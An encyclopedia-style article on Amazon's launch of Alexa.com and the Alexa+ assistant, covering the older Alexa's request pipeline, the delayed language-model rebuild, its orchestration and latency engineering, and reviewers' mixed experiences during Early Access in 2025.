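# Amazon's launch of Alexa.com and the arrival of Alexa+ on the web

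## Alexa and its web address before 2025

Alexa.com is a website where people type and click to use Alexa+, the version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs on large language models. Amazon opened the site on 5 January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, to everyone in Early Access, its trial of Alexa+ for invited or waiting customers. Amazon (2026) presented it as another place to reach an assistant that customers already had on speakers and phones. Aragon Research's *Alexa Unleashed* (2026) describes it as a direct competitor to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which people were already using in browsers.

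Amazon launched Alexa in November 2014 together with the Echo, a speaker with microphones that pick up a voice from across a room. Smaller speakers (the Echo Dot) and models with screens (the Echo Show) followed. Amazon had sold over 20 million of the devices by 2017, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), and by 2023 Amazon put the total for Alexa devices at more than half a billion. People mostly used them for simple tasks, such as checking the weather, setting timers, switching on lights and playing music. *Amazon's big plan to beat ChatGPT* (Eadicicco) cites survey data from August 2025 in which music was still the main use of an Echo.

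### How the older Alexa handled a request

The version of Alexa before Alexa+ was good at short commands, such as "Alexa, set a timer for eight minutes," but bad at nearly everything else people say to each other. This was because of how it processed speech, which Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) described for business customers.

An Echo holds a short stretch of sound in temporary memory and keeps overwriting it. Programs on the device search that sound for the wake word, normally "Alexa", and the device sends no audio until they find it. Then a blue light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including the fraction of a second before the wake word. More powerful programs on the servers check for the wake word again and drop the audio if the first match was a mistake.

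Next, speech recognition software on the servers turns the audio into several candidate strings of text, gives each a confidence score and acts on the highest. Amazon gave the example of a question about the weather in Menlo Park, for which the candidates included "watt is the whether in men lo park". For the timer, "set a timer for ate minutes" would be a plausible wrong candidate.

The winning text then goes to a stage called natural language understanding, which chooses one intent from a fixed list and fills in that intent's slots. An intent is an action the system can perform, and a slot is a blank for a detail of that action. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a description of the system by Amazon's own engineers, likens the intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's parameters. The output therefore works like a call to an API, a defined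 way for one program to request an action from another. *Timers and Such* (2021), a research dataset of spoken commands, illustrates the result for a timer with an intent named SetTimer and slots for the numbers.

Once the slots are full, other software can carry out the request. For many requests, that software is a skill, roughly Alexa's equivalent of a phone app, often written by an outside company. The skill receives the intent and the slot values, but not the voice recording, and sends back text. A speech synthesizer turns the text into audio, and the Echo plays it. For the timer, the user hears a short confirmation and the countdown starts. Toni Reid, an Amazon vice president for Alexa, told CNN that newer Echo models could handle simple requests on the device instead of in the cloud.

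Alexa could ask for a missing detail. If the user said only "Alexa, set the timer", the intent was clear but the slot for the duration was empty, so Alexa asked "Timer for how long?" and the Echo reopened the microphone stream for the answer. This was about as close as the older Alexa came to conversation. Developers could script longer exchanges, but according to *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, Amazon's guide for skill developers, every such dialogue belongs to one intent and exists to collect and confirm its slots.

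If the same person at the stove said, "Alexa, the pasta needs eight minutes," the request would probably fail, though another person in the kitchen would understand it at once. The older Alexa had a duration to put in a slot, but the sentence doesn't mention setting a timer, so very little in it would lead the software to SetTimer.

Amazon's engineers documented many failures of this kind. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who said "don't play this song again skip", which Alexa could not interpret, although it would have understood "thumbs down this song". Another user said "play bazzi angel" and should have said "play beautiful by bazzi". The engineers searched three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers for cases where people had rephrased a failed request and then succeeded.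 They had the system silently replace the failed wording with the successful one, which the existing software already understood. In live tests, this cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30% on the requests it rewrote.

The older Alexa could interpret requests that didn't exactly match a developer's wording. Developers of a skill wrote sample phrases for each intent, and Kumar and colleagues described a two-part system in which one part recognized every phrase on the developer's list while statistical models made a best guess about the rest. That guess still had to be an intent that somebody had defined in advance. When no intent fitted, the developer's code did not receive the customer's words, but the skill could give a stock reply. The wording that Amazon suggested to developers in 2018 began by telling the customer that the skill "can't help you with that".

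Skills were also difficult to use because customers often had to call them by name, as in "ask Plan My Trip to plan a trip from Seattle to Portland". Once inside a skill, they could not use the rest of Alexa until the skill ended. Kumar and colleagues accepted that separating skills made the interaction less natural. The separation also kept outside developers from spoiling Alexa's own functions and helped the catalogue grow past 25,000 skills by November 2017.

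### Language models and the arrival of ChatGPT

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. It learns to predict what comes next from enormous quantities of text and does not start from a list of intents. A model that predicts well enough can continue a conversation on almost any subject and in almost any wording. A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in conversation. The best-known chatbot since late November 2022 has been ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own large language models.

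ChatGPT changed what people expected of a machine that answers questions, and it made Alexa look old. ChatGPT users did not have to learn which phrases worked, and they could follow up, correct themselves or ask for a whole essay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, reportedly called Alexa "dumb as a rock" in March 2023. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon staff tried ChatGPT within hours of its release and found that the code it wrote for controlling some Alexa features was sometimes better than the output of Amazon's internal systems.

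Amazon had experimented with language models before this, but they were much smaller and nowhere near ready for a product. One senior data scientist told Goldman that they had warned managers about the coming wave in mid-2022 but failed to persuade them. After November the company dropped other projects overnight and worked through Christmas on what it could offer customers. A former project manager remembered the mood as "a bit panicked".

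A technical problem lay behind the panic. The older Alexa could interpret few requests, but it reliably carried out the ones it could, such as turning on a light. Early language models could interpret a sentence like "I can't see, turn it all on", but nobody had yet shown that they could turn it into the right command to the right lamp, every time, in millions of homes. Amazon needed an assistant that could carry out tasks in other services as well as answer questions, which the industry calls agentic, or an agent. A chatbot that could discuss lamps but not reliably control them would have been worse than the older Alexa for most Echo owners.

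### The 2023 preview and the delay

Amazon showed its answer on 20 September 2023 (Amazon, 2023). David Limp, then head of its devices business, stood before reporters at Amazon's second headquarters in Virginia and said, "Alexa, let's chat." The assistant replied in a livelier voice than before, talked about Limp's favorite football team and wrote a message to friends about the next game.

In a post about the preview, Amazon promised much more than chat. It described a new language model, custom-built for voice, that would connect through APIs to hundreds of thousands of devices and services. A customer could set up a routine in one sentence, such as announcing bedtime every weeknight at nine, dimming the upstairs lights, turning on the porch light and starting the bedroom fan. Someone who asked about a museum could then ask about its hours without naming it again. On an Echo Show, customers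 who enrolled in face recognition would be able to start talking without a wake word. Amazon also wrote that all this was "not limited to a tab in a browser", though it launched a browser version in January 2026.

According to the post, a free preview would reach American customers "soon". In an interview that Rev (2023) transcribed, Limp promised it by the end of the year to anyone with an Echo. Amazon tested the "let's chat" feature on small groups of customers but never released it widely.

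The fullest explanation comes from more than a dozen former employees who spoke to Goldman in the spring of 2024. One of them said that the model had failed Amazon's internal criteria for release. Like other language models of the time, it made things up and sometimes produced toxic text, which is a serious problem for a device in the family kitchen. The team was also short of training data because years of Alexa recordings were mostly short commands, so it had to generate artificial dialogues to teach the model how people converse. A former research scientist said the model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's competing model, Llama 3.

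The way Amazon had organized Alexa made matters worse. Separate divisions for music, the smart home, shopping and other areas each wanted to fine-tune the shared model by training it further on their own examples. When the music team did so after the home team, the model got better at music and worse at controlling lights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One scientist described the search for a setting that suited a dozen divisions as "almost a lottery". Former employees also complained that Amazon gave its cloud business priority, that the Alexa team had too few of the newest chips, and that privacy concerns kept the team from using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion.

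Amazon disputed much of this. Its spokesperson called the scientists' details "dated", said the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and denied that Alexa had lost priority or that privacy had ruled out Claude, but would not give evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude. The former employees were anonymous, and some were plainly unhappy with Amazon, so their accounts warrant some caution.

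The documents that Del Rey obtained in November 2024 are harder to dismiss, because Amazon's own staff wrote them for internal use between August and early November of that year. They record at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the new Alexa, the last of them 14 November, all of which Amazon missed. Testers had rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, below the company's target of 5.5. Employees wrote that latency, the wait between a request and the response, remained "a critical issue". Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, had described a constant tension between accuracy and speed in an interview with Amazon years earlier. A large language model made that tension worse, and people who are used to a light coming on as soon as they ask notice a delay.

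According to the same documents, just over 300 skills would be ready at launch, compared with about 100,000 on the existing service, and 3.8 million people had Echo devices too old for the new version. But Amazon also planned to let customers order a ride from Uber or book a table through OpenTable by asking in ordinary language. As Del Rey cautioned, the documents were a snapshot, and Amazon may have fixed some of the problems soon afterwards.

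The critics and Amazon agreed that one cause of the delay was the difficulty of getting language models to act reliably through APIs. Amazon had called this one of the "unsolved challenges" of language models in its 2023 post. Former employees described the same problem in 2024, and that November the spokesperson gave it as the reason Amazon could not simply lay a new model over the old service. Outsiders cannot settle the disputes about chips and priorities, but this explanation does not depend on them. Amazon announced the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025.

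### What Alexa.com was before

The web address is older than the assistant. Brewster Kahle and Bruce Gilliat founded Alexa Internet in April 1996, and Amazon bought it in 1999 for $250 million in stock (PPC Land gives the same price). The company estimated how popular websites were, using data from people who had installed its browser toolbar, and later its browser extensions, and from sites that had added its code to their pages. For years, people commonly used its ranking to judge the size of sites whose owners would not publish figures. The voice assistant that arrived in 2014 had the same name and owner but a different function.

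Amazon announced in December 2021 that it would close the service. It gave no reason, according to The Independent's *Amazon is shutting down Alexa internet-tracking service*. The *End of Service Notice* that replaced the site gives the closing date as 1 May 2022, with the browser extension continuing to supply rankings until that December. The closure left Amazon with a short, well-known web address that matched its assistant's name, and by August 2024 the address led to a landing page for Alexa products.

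## Alexa+ in February 2025: how the new assistant works

Amazon announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025 at an event in New York. Day and Gurman (2025), in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, called it the biggest overhaul since Amazon introduced the assistant. Panos Panay, who had come from Microsoft in 2023 to replace David Limp as head of the devices business, presented only Alexa+ and no new hardware. In demonstrations, Alexa+ reserved a table, ordered groceries and booked an Uber, which the older Alexa mostly could not do. Panay said afterwards that everything on stage ran live except a film about features for children. Alexa+ was included in Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and cost $19.99 a month without it.

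In *Amazon’s Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa’s AI overhaul*, a March 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Patel questioned Panay at length about the design. Panay mentioned in passing that Amazon would also launch Alexa.com, for use on a PC. The website uses the same system, so most of what follows applies to typed requests as well as spoken ones.

### From a sentence to an action

A language model can't book a table just by writing about it, because a restaurant's booking system accepts API calls, not conversation. Amazon wrote in a technical post on the day of the announcement that its engineers had built a new architecture to connect language models to such systems. Its main function is orchestration, which means deciding which models and services handle a request, and in what order.

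Amazon groups the services into "experts," which Amazon (2025) defined as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" that accomplish one type of task, such as playing music, controlling the home or making reservations. Patel suggested thinking of them as apps, which is a fair comparison except that the software picks the expert, so the customer never opens one.

As Panay described the process, a language model at the base determines what the customer wants. Another model chooses the model best suited to the job, which then picks one or more experts, as needed. Software that Panay called a runtime coordinates the experts, and the customer receives a single reply.

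Amazon's engineers explained the later steps at re:Invent, the annual conference of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Kazuya posted an automatic transcript of their talk as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. One speaker, Sai Rupanagudi, leads the Alexa AI product team and has someone come in to feed a dog, Daisy, during working hours. Rupanagudi asked Alexa+ to send a message on any day when Daisy had not eaten by noon.

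When the system detects the wake word, it looks up the customer's account and the device's time zone before it receives the request, in case they are needed. To interpret the request, the language model needs facts about the household, including that Daisy is a dog, what she looks like, and which cameras the family owns from Ring, Amazon's home security brand.

Then it has to choose an expert. Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, said that a notification expert, a reminder expert and a calendar expert could each plausibly handle a request that begins "let me know". Tran thought this was probably the hardest and most important step, because later steps can rarely repair a wrong choice. Next the model picks one of the expert's APIs, such as the one for creating reminders, and fills in the time, condition, repeat frequency, recipient and message. The software calls the API, and Alexa+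 acknowledges the request within a couple of seconds. If the camera has not recorded a golden retriever eating by noon, Rupanagudi gets a notification.

The end of this process looks a lot like the older Alexa's intents and slots, but the customer's wording matters much less. Panay gave the example of a customer who says "I'm making a ramen egg" and gets an eight-minute timer without asking for one. The older software would very likely have failed on that sentence, as it would have on the example of the pasta that needs eight minutes. Panay had left the egg example out of the show because, he said, "I didn't want the timer headline."

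### One sentence, two experts

According to Panay, the older Alexa could call only one API at a time. Alexa+ can make several calls in a row. In an example from Amazon's post, a customer asks Alexa+ to book a table for lunch and let a friend know, so it makes the reservation and then texts the friend the plan.

In Panay's favorite example, Panay was leaving the house and asked Alexa to find the photos of Mary, a member of the household, start a slideshow and put music behind it. After a search for pictures of Mary, the photos expert turned the results into a slideshow and called the music expert. The request didn't name any music, so the system chose a playlist. Panay said that all this took under two seconds.

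Still walking out, Panay then asked for something Mary would like, without repeating the wake word, and the music changed. To interpret that request, a system needs to retain the previous one and have some information about Mary's taste.

The two-second figure comes from an anecdote that the executive in charge of the product told about their own house, and Amazon published no measurements with it. Patel also established that the photos had to be in Amazon's photo service and that the household needed a compatible music service, such as Spotify or Amazon's own.

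Several parts of Amazon also had to cooperate. Photos belonged to Panay's group, but music, video and shopping had their own leaders, and former employees had told Goldman in 2024 that such divisions pulled the shared model in different directions. Panay said Amazon had since set company-wide goals for Alexa. He had also reorganized the Alexa group into two teams, one responsible for the AI software across all of Alexa's functions and the other for the product. Outsiders can't easily check how well this worked, and Panay had every reason to describe it favorably. Still, the slideshow could not have worked without some arrangement of this kind.

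### Services without an API

Many companies have no API that outsiders can use, or have one that covers only some of what a customer might want. For these cases, Amazon built Alexa+ to operate websites as a person would, by moving through pages and filling in forms. In Amazon's example of a broken oven, Alexa+ goes to Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, finds a repairer, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back. Amazon demonstrated something similar with a Miele appliance at the event, though Patel noted that the feature was not quite ready.

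Thumbtack had given permission for this, so Patel asked why Amazon didn't use an API, which would be more predictable. Panay answered that some partners don't want to do the work an API requires. He said that getting almost to a completed booking by browsing was not that hard, but that authorization and payment were the trickiest part. He would not explain how Amazon handled them.

Patel also had a commercial objection, which he called the DoorDash problem. If people ask Alexa for food and Alexa picks who delivers it, delivery companies such as DoorDash become interchangeable. They can't show advertisements to a program that reads their website or sell it a subscription, and their margins shrink. Patel asked why they would take part. Panay replied that customers have preferences and would get a choice. Patel doubted that anyone cares which company delivers their food, and Panay did not have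 much of an answer to that. The objection matters for the whole design because Amazon had decided to work with partners instead of letting Alexa+ use any website it could reach, and an assistant that acts through other companies can do only as much as they allow.

### Nova, Claude and the choice between them

Alexa+ used several language models, whereas the 2023 preview had used one. In its post, Amazon named two model families, its own Nova, released in late 2024, and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon had agreed to invest about $8 billion in Anthropic. Both families run on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers customers models from various companies. According to the post, a routing system matches each request to a model to balance accuracy and speed.

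Panay told Patel that about 70% of utterances were going through Nova and 30% through Anthropic's models, and that the split changed with what people asked for. The system prioritizes understanding, then accuracy, then speed. Panay declined to explain how it makes the choice, saying, "I won't get into the details."

A dispute over these numbers began within two days of the announcement. *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025), a CNBC report republished by NBC Miami, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Claude was handling the vast majority of questions, including those that took more "intellectual heft", while Amazon's models did the easier work. Amazon called this false, and its spokesperson wrote that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests.

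Some of this conflict could come from how conversations are counted. Switching off a lamp and planning a holiday might each count as one conversation, so a model with 30% of the traffic could still be handling most of the difficult requests. But that can't explain why the two accounts disagree about which model answered more questions. Amazon gave its figure on the record, but those four weeks came before the public trial began, so the figure describes Amazon's own testing and is little guide to what happened once ordinary customers arrived.

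Most customers would not know which model had answered them. Amazon wrote that it optimizes every model in the system to reflect Alexa's personality. Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Patel at the event that he could sometimes tell when Claude was talking, but thought nobody else would.

Amazon kept the option of changing model suppliers. According to VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa*, Daniel Rausch, the vice president for Alexa and Echo, said the assistant would stay "model agnostic" and that Amazon could bring in other models. Tran later said the team built for many models partly out of necessity, because the early ones were weak and it had to keep swapping them.

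By 2026, cost had also become a reason to swap models. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarizes internal documents from late 2025 to early 2026, obtained by Business Insider, in which Amazon was moving requests from Claude to its own models to save money. The move was evidently incomplete, because in June The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) still listed Alexa among the Amazon products that relied heavily on Claude. The article also reports that a new contract would make Amazon pay Anthropic by the token from 2027.

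Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon began retiring most of its main Nova models in July to concentrate on a single new one, due at re:Invent that autumn. An AWS page about Alexa+ still named both Nova and Claude that month.

OpenAI is a possible third supplier. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that its own developers would be able to use customized OpenAI models, alongside Nova, in products for customers. The announcement did not name Alexa+ as one of those products, and Amazon declined to specify which products it meant, according to Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop* (2026).

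Amazon has said publicly which model families it started with and roughly how it split the work in one month of testing. In its posts, it doesn't specify which versions of Nova or Claude it used, or what rule the router follows.

### Why a language model was not enough

Panay said that when he joined Amazon, people first asked him why the company didn't just replace Alexa's existing software with a language model. "It won't work," he answered. He said an assistant built that way would only talk, at great length, and "sound like you're talking to the internet", and everything else Alexa did would break.

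Rupanagudi gave the example of someone remarking that it looks dark in a room. Most people would look for a light switch. A language model might first write several sentences about what the remark could mean, then look for lights, and then try to turn on one that does not exist in the house. An invented detail is more likely to cause problems when a system is about to act on it than when a chatbot only mentions it.

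Alexa+ also had to keep existing functions working. Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices, and their owners had spent years setting up morning routines, connecting lamps and using Alexa to check on their grandparents. Those functions depended on thousands of existing APIs. Panay wanted the new assistant on as many of the old devices as possible and accepted losing only some that were eight or nine years old. Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025) also linked the project's bumpy progress to this goal of backward compatibility. According to Panay, companies whose products already worked with Alexa did not have to write any new code, which left all of the adapting to Amazon.

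Accuracy was the first problem Tran described. A request passes through several choices (expert, API, parameters, values), and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. As a hypothetical example, if the model gets each of four choices right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

The engineers first tried to improve accuracy by adding examples to the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the customer's words. Each example paired a sample request with the correct API calls. This helped for a while, so they added another example whenever they found a bug. Eventually the additions made accuracy worse, because some examples contradicted each other, others fitted one case too closely, and the model missed instructions as the prompt grew longer.

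Household facts in the prompt caused similar trouble. A list of the lights in a home helps the model with "turn on the lights" but makes it worse at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, where pushing in one side makes another bulge. Training the earlier model had led to the same conflict between tasks, but here changing the prompt was enough to cause it.

The engineers got better results by removing many of the examples and redesigning the APIs so that their names and structure made their purpose clear. They found that even a correct instruction could do harm if it was too obvious. For example, a model doesn't need an instruction to use an API called "create reminder" to create reminders. They also became more selective about context, so that a model choosing speakers would have information about the five in the house and would not invent 62 more.

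### The problem of delay

Once the system was accurate enough, it was far too slow. MacRumors' *Amazon to Launch New AI-Powered Alexa Using Anthropic's Claude* (2024) reports, citing Reuters, that early versions running on Amazon's own models sometimes took six or seven seconds to reply. People who type to a chatbot will put up with watching an answer appear word by word, so slow replies are less of a problem for Alexa+ in a browser than in a kitchen.

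Amazon's engineers first tried to reduce delays with methods that programmers have long used. They ran independent API calls at the same time, fetched information that was likely to be needed, and began processing a sentence before the speaker had finished it. These methods were not enough because most of the delay came from the language model.

A model processes the tokens of its prompt quickly but produces its output one token at a time. Tran said that with the models Amazon was using, an output token took orders of magnitude longer than an input token. Chain of thought, a popular way of improving accuracy, adds output tokens because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The engineers used it to find bugs but turned it off in the customer version because of the delay.

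The engineers also used prompt caching to keep the model from repeating work. Much of the prompt is the same for every request, such as the description of Alexa's role and the list of available experts. The system saves the result of processing that part and reuses it. The saved work is good only up to the first point where a new prompt differs, so the stable text has to come first. Caching is now a standard feature, but Tran said that it was not available when Amazon needed it and that the company had to develop it with its model suppliers. The engineers also replaced long identifiers, which differ between customers, with short stand-ins and restored the originals afterwards. This shortened the prompt and let more requests share the same saved work.

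Models give extra weight to whatever comes near the end of a prompt, so arranging the prompt to suit caching could also change the model's behavior.

Another method, speculative execution, sends the same request to a small, fast model and a larger, more accurate one. The system starts acting on the small model's answer without waiting for the large model. If the two answers match, the customer gets a faster response. If they differ, the system drops the first attempt and uses the large model's answer. This is safe only when the early action is harmless or can be undone. For example, looking up a playlist too soon does no harm, but turning on the wrong light could wake someone.

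Tran said that by far the biggest gain came from using the language model less often. The engineers combined series of small API calls, each of which had required its own decision by the model, into one or a few larger calls. Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop," need no language model at all, and Panay said that the system could handle some simple commands on the device itself. The documents that TechNews summarizes show that Amazon also used methods like these, including caching and more fixed replies, to cut its computing costs.

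### Reliable but not robotic

As the engineers tuned Alexa+ to be faster and more consistent, it became more robotic and lost some of the personality that people enjoy in chatbots, so the team had to restore some of the variety it had just removed. A language model can give different answers to the same request, which is a problem for commands like "Turn on the lights" but often useful in conversation. When a user says "I'm bored," for example, the response should vary. Tran said that Alexa+ might offer music, return to last week's talk about holidays or tell an old joke.

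Amazon used grounding for factual answers, partly because a model's training data goes out of date. Grounding means supplying the model with current information from outside and having it base its answer on that. For news, Amazon made agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets. It also placed safety checks on the models' inputs and outputs. *From demo to production* (Sivashunmugam, 2026), an Amazon paper, covers lessons from putting generative search into Alexa+.

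The engineers were candid, more so than Panay, about what had gone wrong during the rebuild, but neither their talk nor Amazon's technical post includes the finished assistant's error rate or average response time. Amazon was still working on longer tasks in the summer of 2026, when Tate (2026), in *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*, described a project code-named Moonraker that would help Alexa handle requests with several steps.

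## The Early Access trial and the first view of the website, March to December 2025

Amazon started Early Access in the United States on 31 March 2025, about a month after it announced Alexa+. The trial was free, even for people without Prime, but Amazon selected only customers who owned an Echo Show 8, 10, 15 or 21, all of which have screens, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in the US*. Anyone who bought one of these models also got priority, according to Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Available for Over 1 Million Testers in the US* (2025).

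Some features Amazon had shown in February were missing on the first day. iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Early Access Debuts, But Key Features Missing For Now* (2025) cites internal documents, viewed by The Washington Post, that listed several delayed features, including ordering takeout through Grubhub by voice. Some were months away.

### From 100,000 users to tens of millions

At first, Alexa+ users were hard to find. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an earnings call that it had reached more than 100,000 users and that they had responded well, according to CX Dive (2025). Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (2025) dates the call to 1 May and says he acknowledged that the technology was still "primitive" and "inaccurate".

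In May, Amazon spokesperson Eric Sveum said that "hundreds of thousands" of people had Alexa+. In June he gave The Verge the figure it reported in *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* (2025). In July Amazon told one of The Verge's reviewers that Alexa+ was in "many millions" of homes, and on 31 July Amazon (2025) wrote in its quarterly results that it had expanded the trial to "millions of customers". By 5 January 2026, when Amazon opened the website to everyone in the trial, the figure was "tens of millions of customers".

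All these numbers come from Amazon, and they measure access to Alexa+ rather than use. Amazon changed the unit from users to people to homes to customers, so the numbers don't give a reliable growth rate. But the count grew at least a hundredfold in eight months, and the changes in unit can explain only a little of that growth.

Panay deliberately held the trial back. In TechRadar's *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+*, he explained that Amazon wanted to fix every problem first because hundreds of millions of customers were coming from the older Alexa and were "not starting from zero". He admitted that he was occasionally tempted to give it to everyone.

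Amazon made it easier to join the trial in the autumn. The Verge reported that new Echo devices came with Alexa+ out of the box and that people who bought a new Fire TV could have it too. According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon is giving away free Alexa+ early access*, people could join a waiting list, from which Amazon was sending invitations in waves, or skip it by buying a 2025 Echo. Two of the qualifying models, the Echo Dot Max and the Echo Studio, were speakers without screens. The trial reached Canada on 20 November, with new invitations every week, according to Now Toronto.

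On 8 December, Panay told a conference in San Francisco that Amazon was giving access that week to the people on its long waiting list and to anyone with an Echo device (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). Some of the oldest Echo speakers cannot run Alexa+, however, so the offer did not cover every Echo owner.

### Conversation and basic commands

Reviewers agreed that Alexa+ was much easier to talk to. Tuohy described her first day with it, in July 2025, in *24 hours with Alexa Plus* for The Verge. She found that she could ramble, cough or change a request halfway through and still get a sensible response. When she cooked salmon tacos with it, she asked for the spices while she stood at the spice cupboard and for the cooking time while she loaded the air fryer, and it set a timer when she said "Set a timer for that."

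Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) was just as positive on this point. When its reviewer, who got access in October, said "it's really damp in the bathroom," Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It also understood almost everything his five-year-old son asked, whereas the older Alexa had regularly failed to understand the boy when he paused or repeated words.

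Both reviewers set up smart home routines by describing them aloud, a feature Amazon had promised in its 2023 preview. Tuohy asked for dimmer lights in two rooms, relaxing music and the thermostat set to 76 degrees every night at six. Setting this up took a couple of minutes of back and forth, and the routine then ran on schedule.

But Alexa+ also failed at things the older Alexa did every day. The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times review from August, describes a morning when the reviewer asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm and nothing happened. The older Alexa had handled the same request hundreds of times. Fortune reporter Del Rey wrote in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025) that Alexa+ said Spotify was playing when the room was silent, unless the request named the Echo Show that should play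 it.

Tuohy already had a routine that started her Bosch coffee machine when she asked Alexa to make her a coffee. Alexa+ answered that it couldn't make coffee, apparently because it took the phrase as a request to make the coffee itself, not as the name of a routine. She got her coffee by asking for the routine explicitly, but the next morning Alexa+ told her, "I can't run Routines on demand."

The Verge's *Alexa Plus is smarter* reported that the coffee machine was still causing trouble months later, as was a bathroom fan. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Siegler, the reviewer said the older Alexa had run the fan for 15 minutes whenever asked. Alexa+ sometimes created a routine to do this but didn't run it, and at other times turned the fan on and never turned it off. A dozen attempts produced no consistent result.

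An Amazon spokesperson suggested fixing the Spotify problem by changing the default device in the Alexa app, but Del Rey gave up after about ten minutes of trying. Daniel Rausch of Amazon told the New York Times reviewer that the company had "some edges to sand" and would soon fix many of the flaws.

Rausch attributed the problems to the unpredictability of language models and to the habits of longtime customers, who had learned to "speak Alexa" by phrasing requests in ways they knew would work and might now need some retraining. That reasonably explains the trouble with the coffee routine, which depended on a set phrase. It doesn't excuse the problem with the fan, because a request to run a fan for 15 minutes is ordinary English that no customer should have to relearn.

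Alexa+ had been much slower before outsiders tried it. At one early demonstration inside Amazon, a song took over half a minute to start. Rausch called the wait "excruciating" and said it made the team think again. Amazon eventually combined more than 70 AI models behind one voice. Alexa+ still wasn't quick at everything. In a trial later that summer, GeekWire found that it took a while to process photographs of posters, and Siegler's complaints about the assistant in The Verge's review included "slower". Rausch answered that Amazon was asking the models "to do something quite hard".

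### Wrong answers

Reviewers caught factual mistakes despite Amazon's use of grounding. The New York Times reviewer asked Alexa+ to look up the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-testing site, and put it in an Amazon cart. Alexa+ named an OXO grater, but Wirecutter's pick was a Cuisipro. The reviewer noticed the mistake before ordering. Alexa+ also gave Consumer Reports the wrong day for a snowstorm.

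Tuohy was planning a family camping trip when Alexa+ told her that two-day tickets to the Dollywood theme park cost $42 a day, or $84 in total. The park's website charged $122. Amazon acknowledged that accurate, real-time information was a "known limitation" of Alexa+. Tuohy thought that a false statement spoken confidently in the kitchen was worse than one in a text window, because someone at a phone or computer can quickly look it up. Alexa.com users would be able to check answers in the same browser.

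### Bookings and missing features

In a second July article, *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, Tuohy described giving Alexa+ three jobs, one of which went well. Alexa+ found balcony seats for a Chris Isaak concert at $98.15 each and took her through Ticketmaster to a checkout page with her card details already filled in. She canceled there, and Alexa+ released the tickets. Later that day she learned from a message in the app that anyone with access to her Alexa devices could order tickets, and she wanted Amazon to add a PIN.

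Alexa+ got the date of the restaurant booking wrong. Tuohy asked for a Friday two weeks away, and Alexa+ offered her "Friday, July 31st", but 31 July 2025 was a Thursday. OpenTable then confirmed a table for the Thursday. When Tuohy complained, Alexa+ moved the booking to Friday, 1 August, and corrected her calendar, but she could have done it all faster in OpenTable's app.

The third task she gave Alexa+, similar to Amazon's broken oven example, was to find an electrician for a sprinkler pump. Alexa+ asked her some questions, said it was sending her request through Thumbtack's website, and then went quiet. A few hours later the electrician texted asking her to get in touch, so she still had to schedule the appointment herself.

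Other people's results were just as mixed. Del Rey ordered an Uber without trouble in July. When Consumer Reports tried it in the autumn, Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when the reviewer asked. OpenTable worked for Consumer Reports, but Del Rey could not book a new sushi restaurant because it used another reservation service, Resy, so Alexa+ offered the restaurant's phone number. These attempts show that failures were easy to come across, but there were too few to establish how often bookings failed.

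Panay told Del Rey that more partnerships were coming but would not name them. By December he was claiming more than 150 partners, according to Gerut. Consumer Reports found only six services working in the new Alexa+ store: OpenTable, Uber, Ticketmaster, Thumbtack, the travel publisher Fodor's and Amazon's own emergency service. Panay was probably also counting other kinds of partner, such as news publishers. The store still listed Grubhub as coming soon, about nine months after Amazon announced it.

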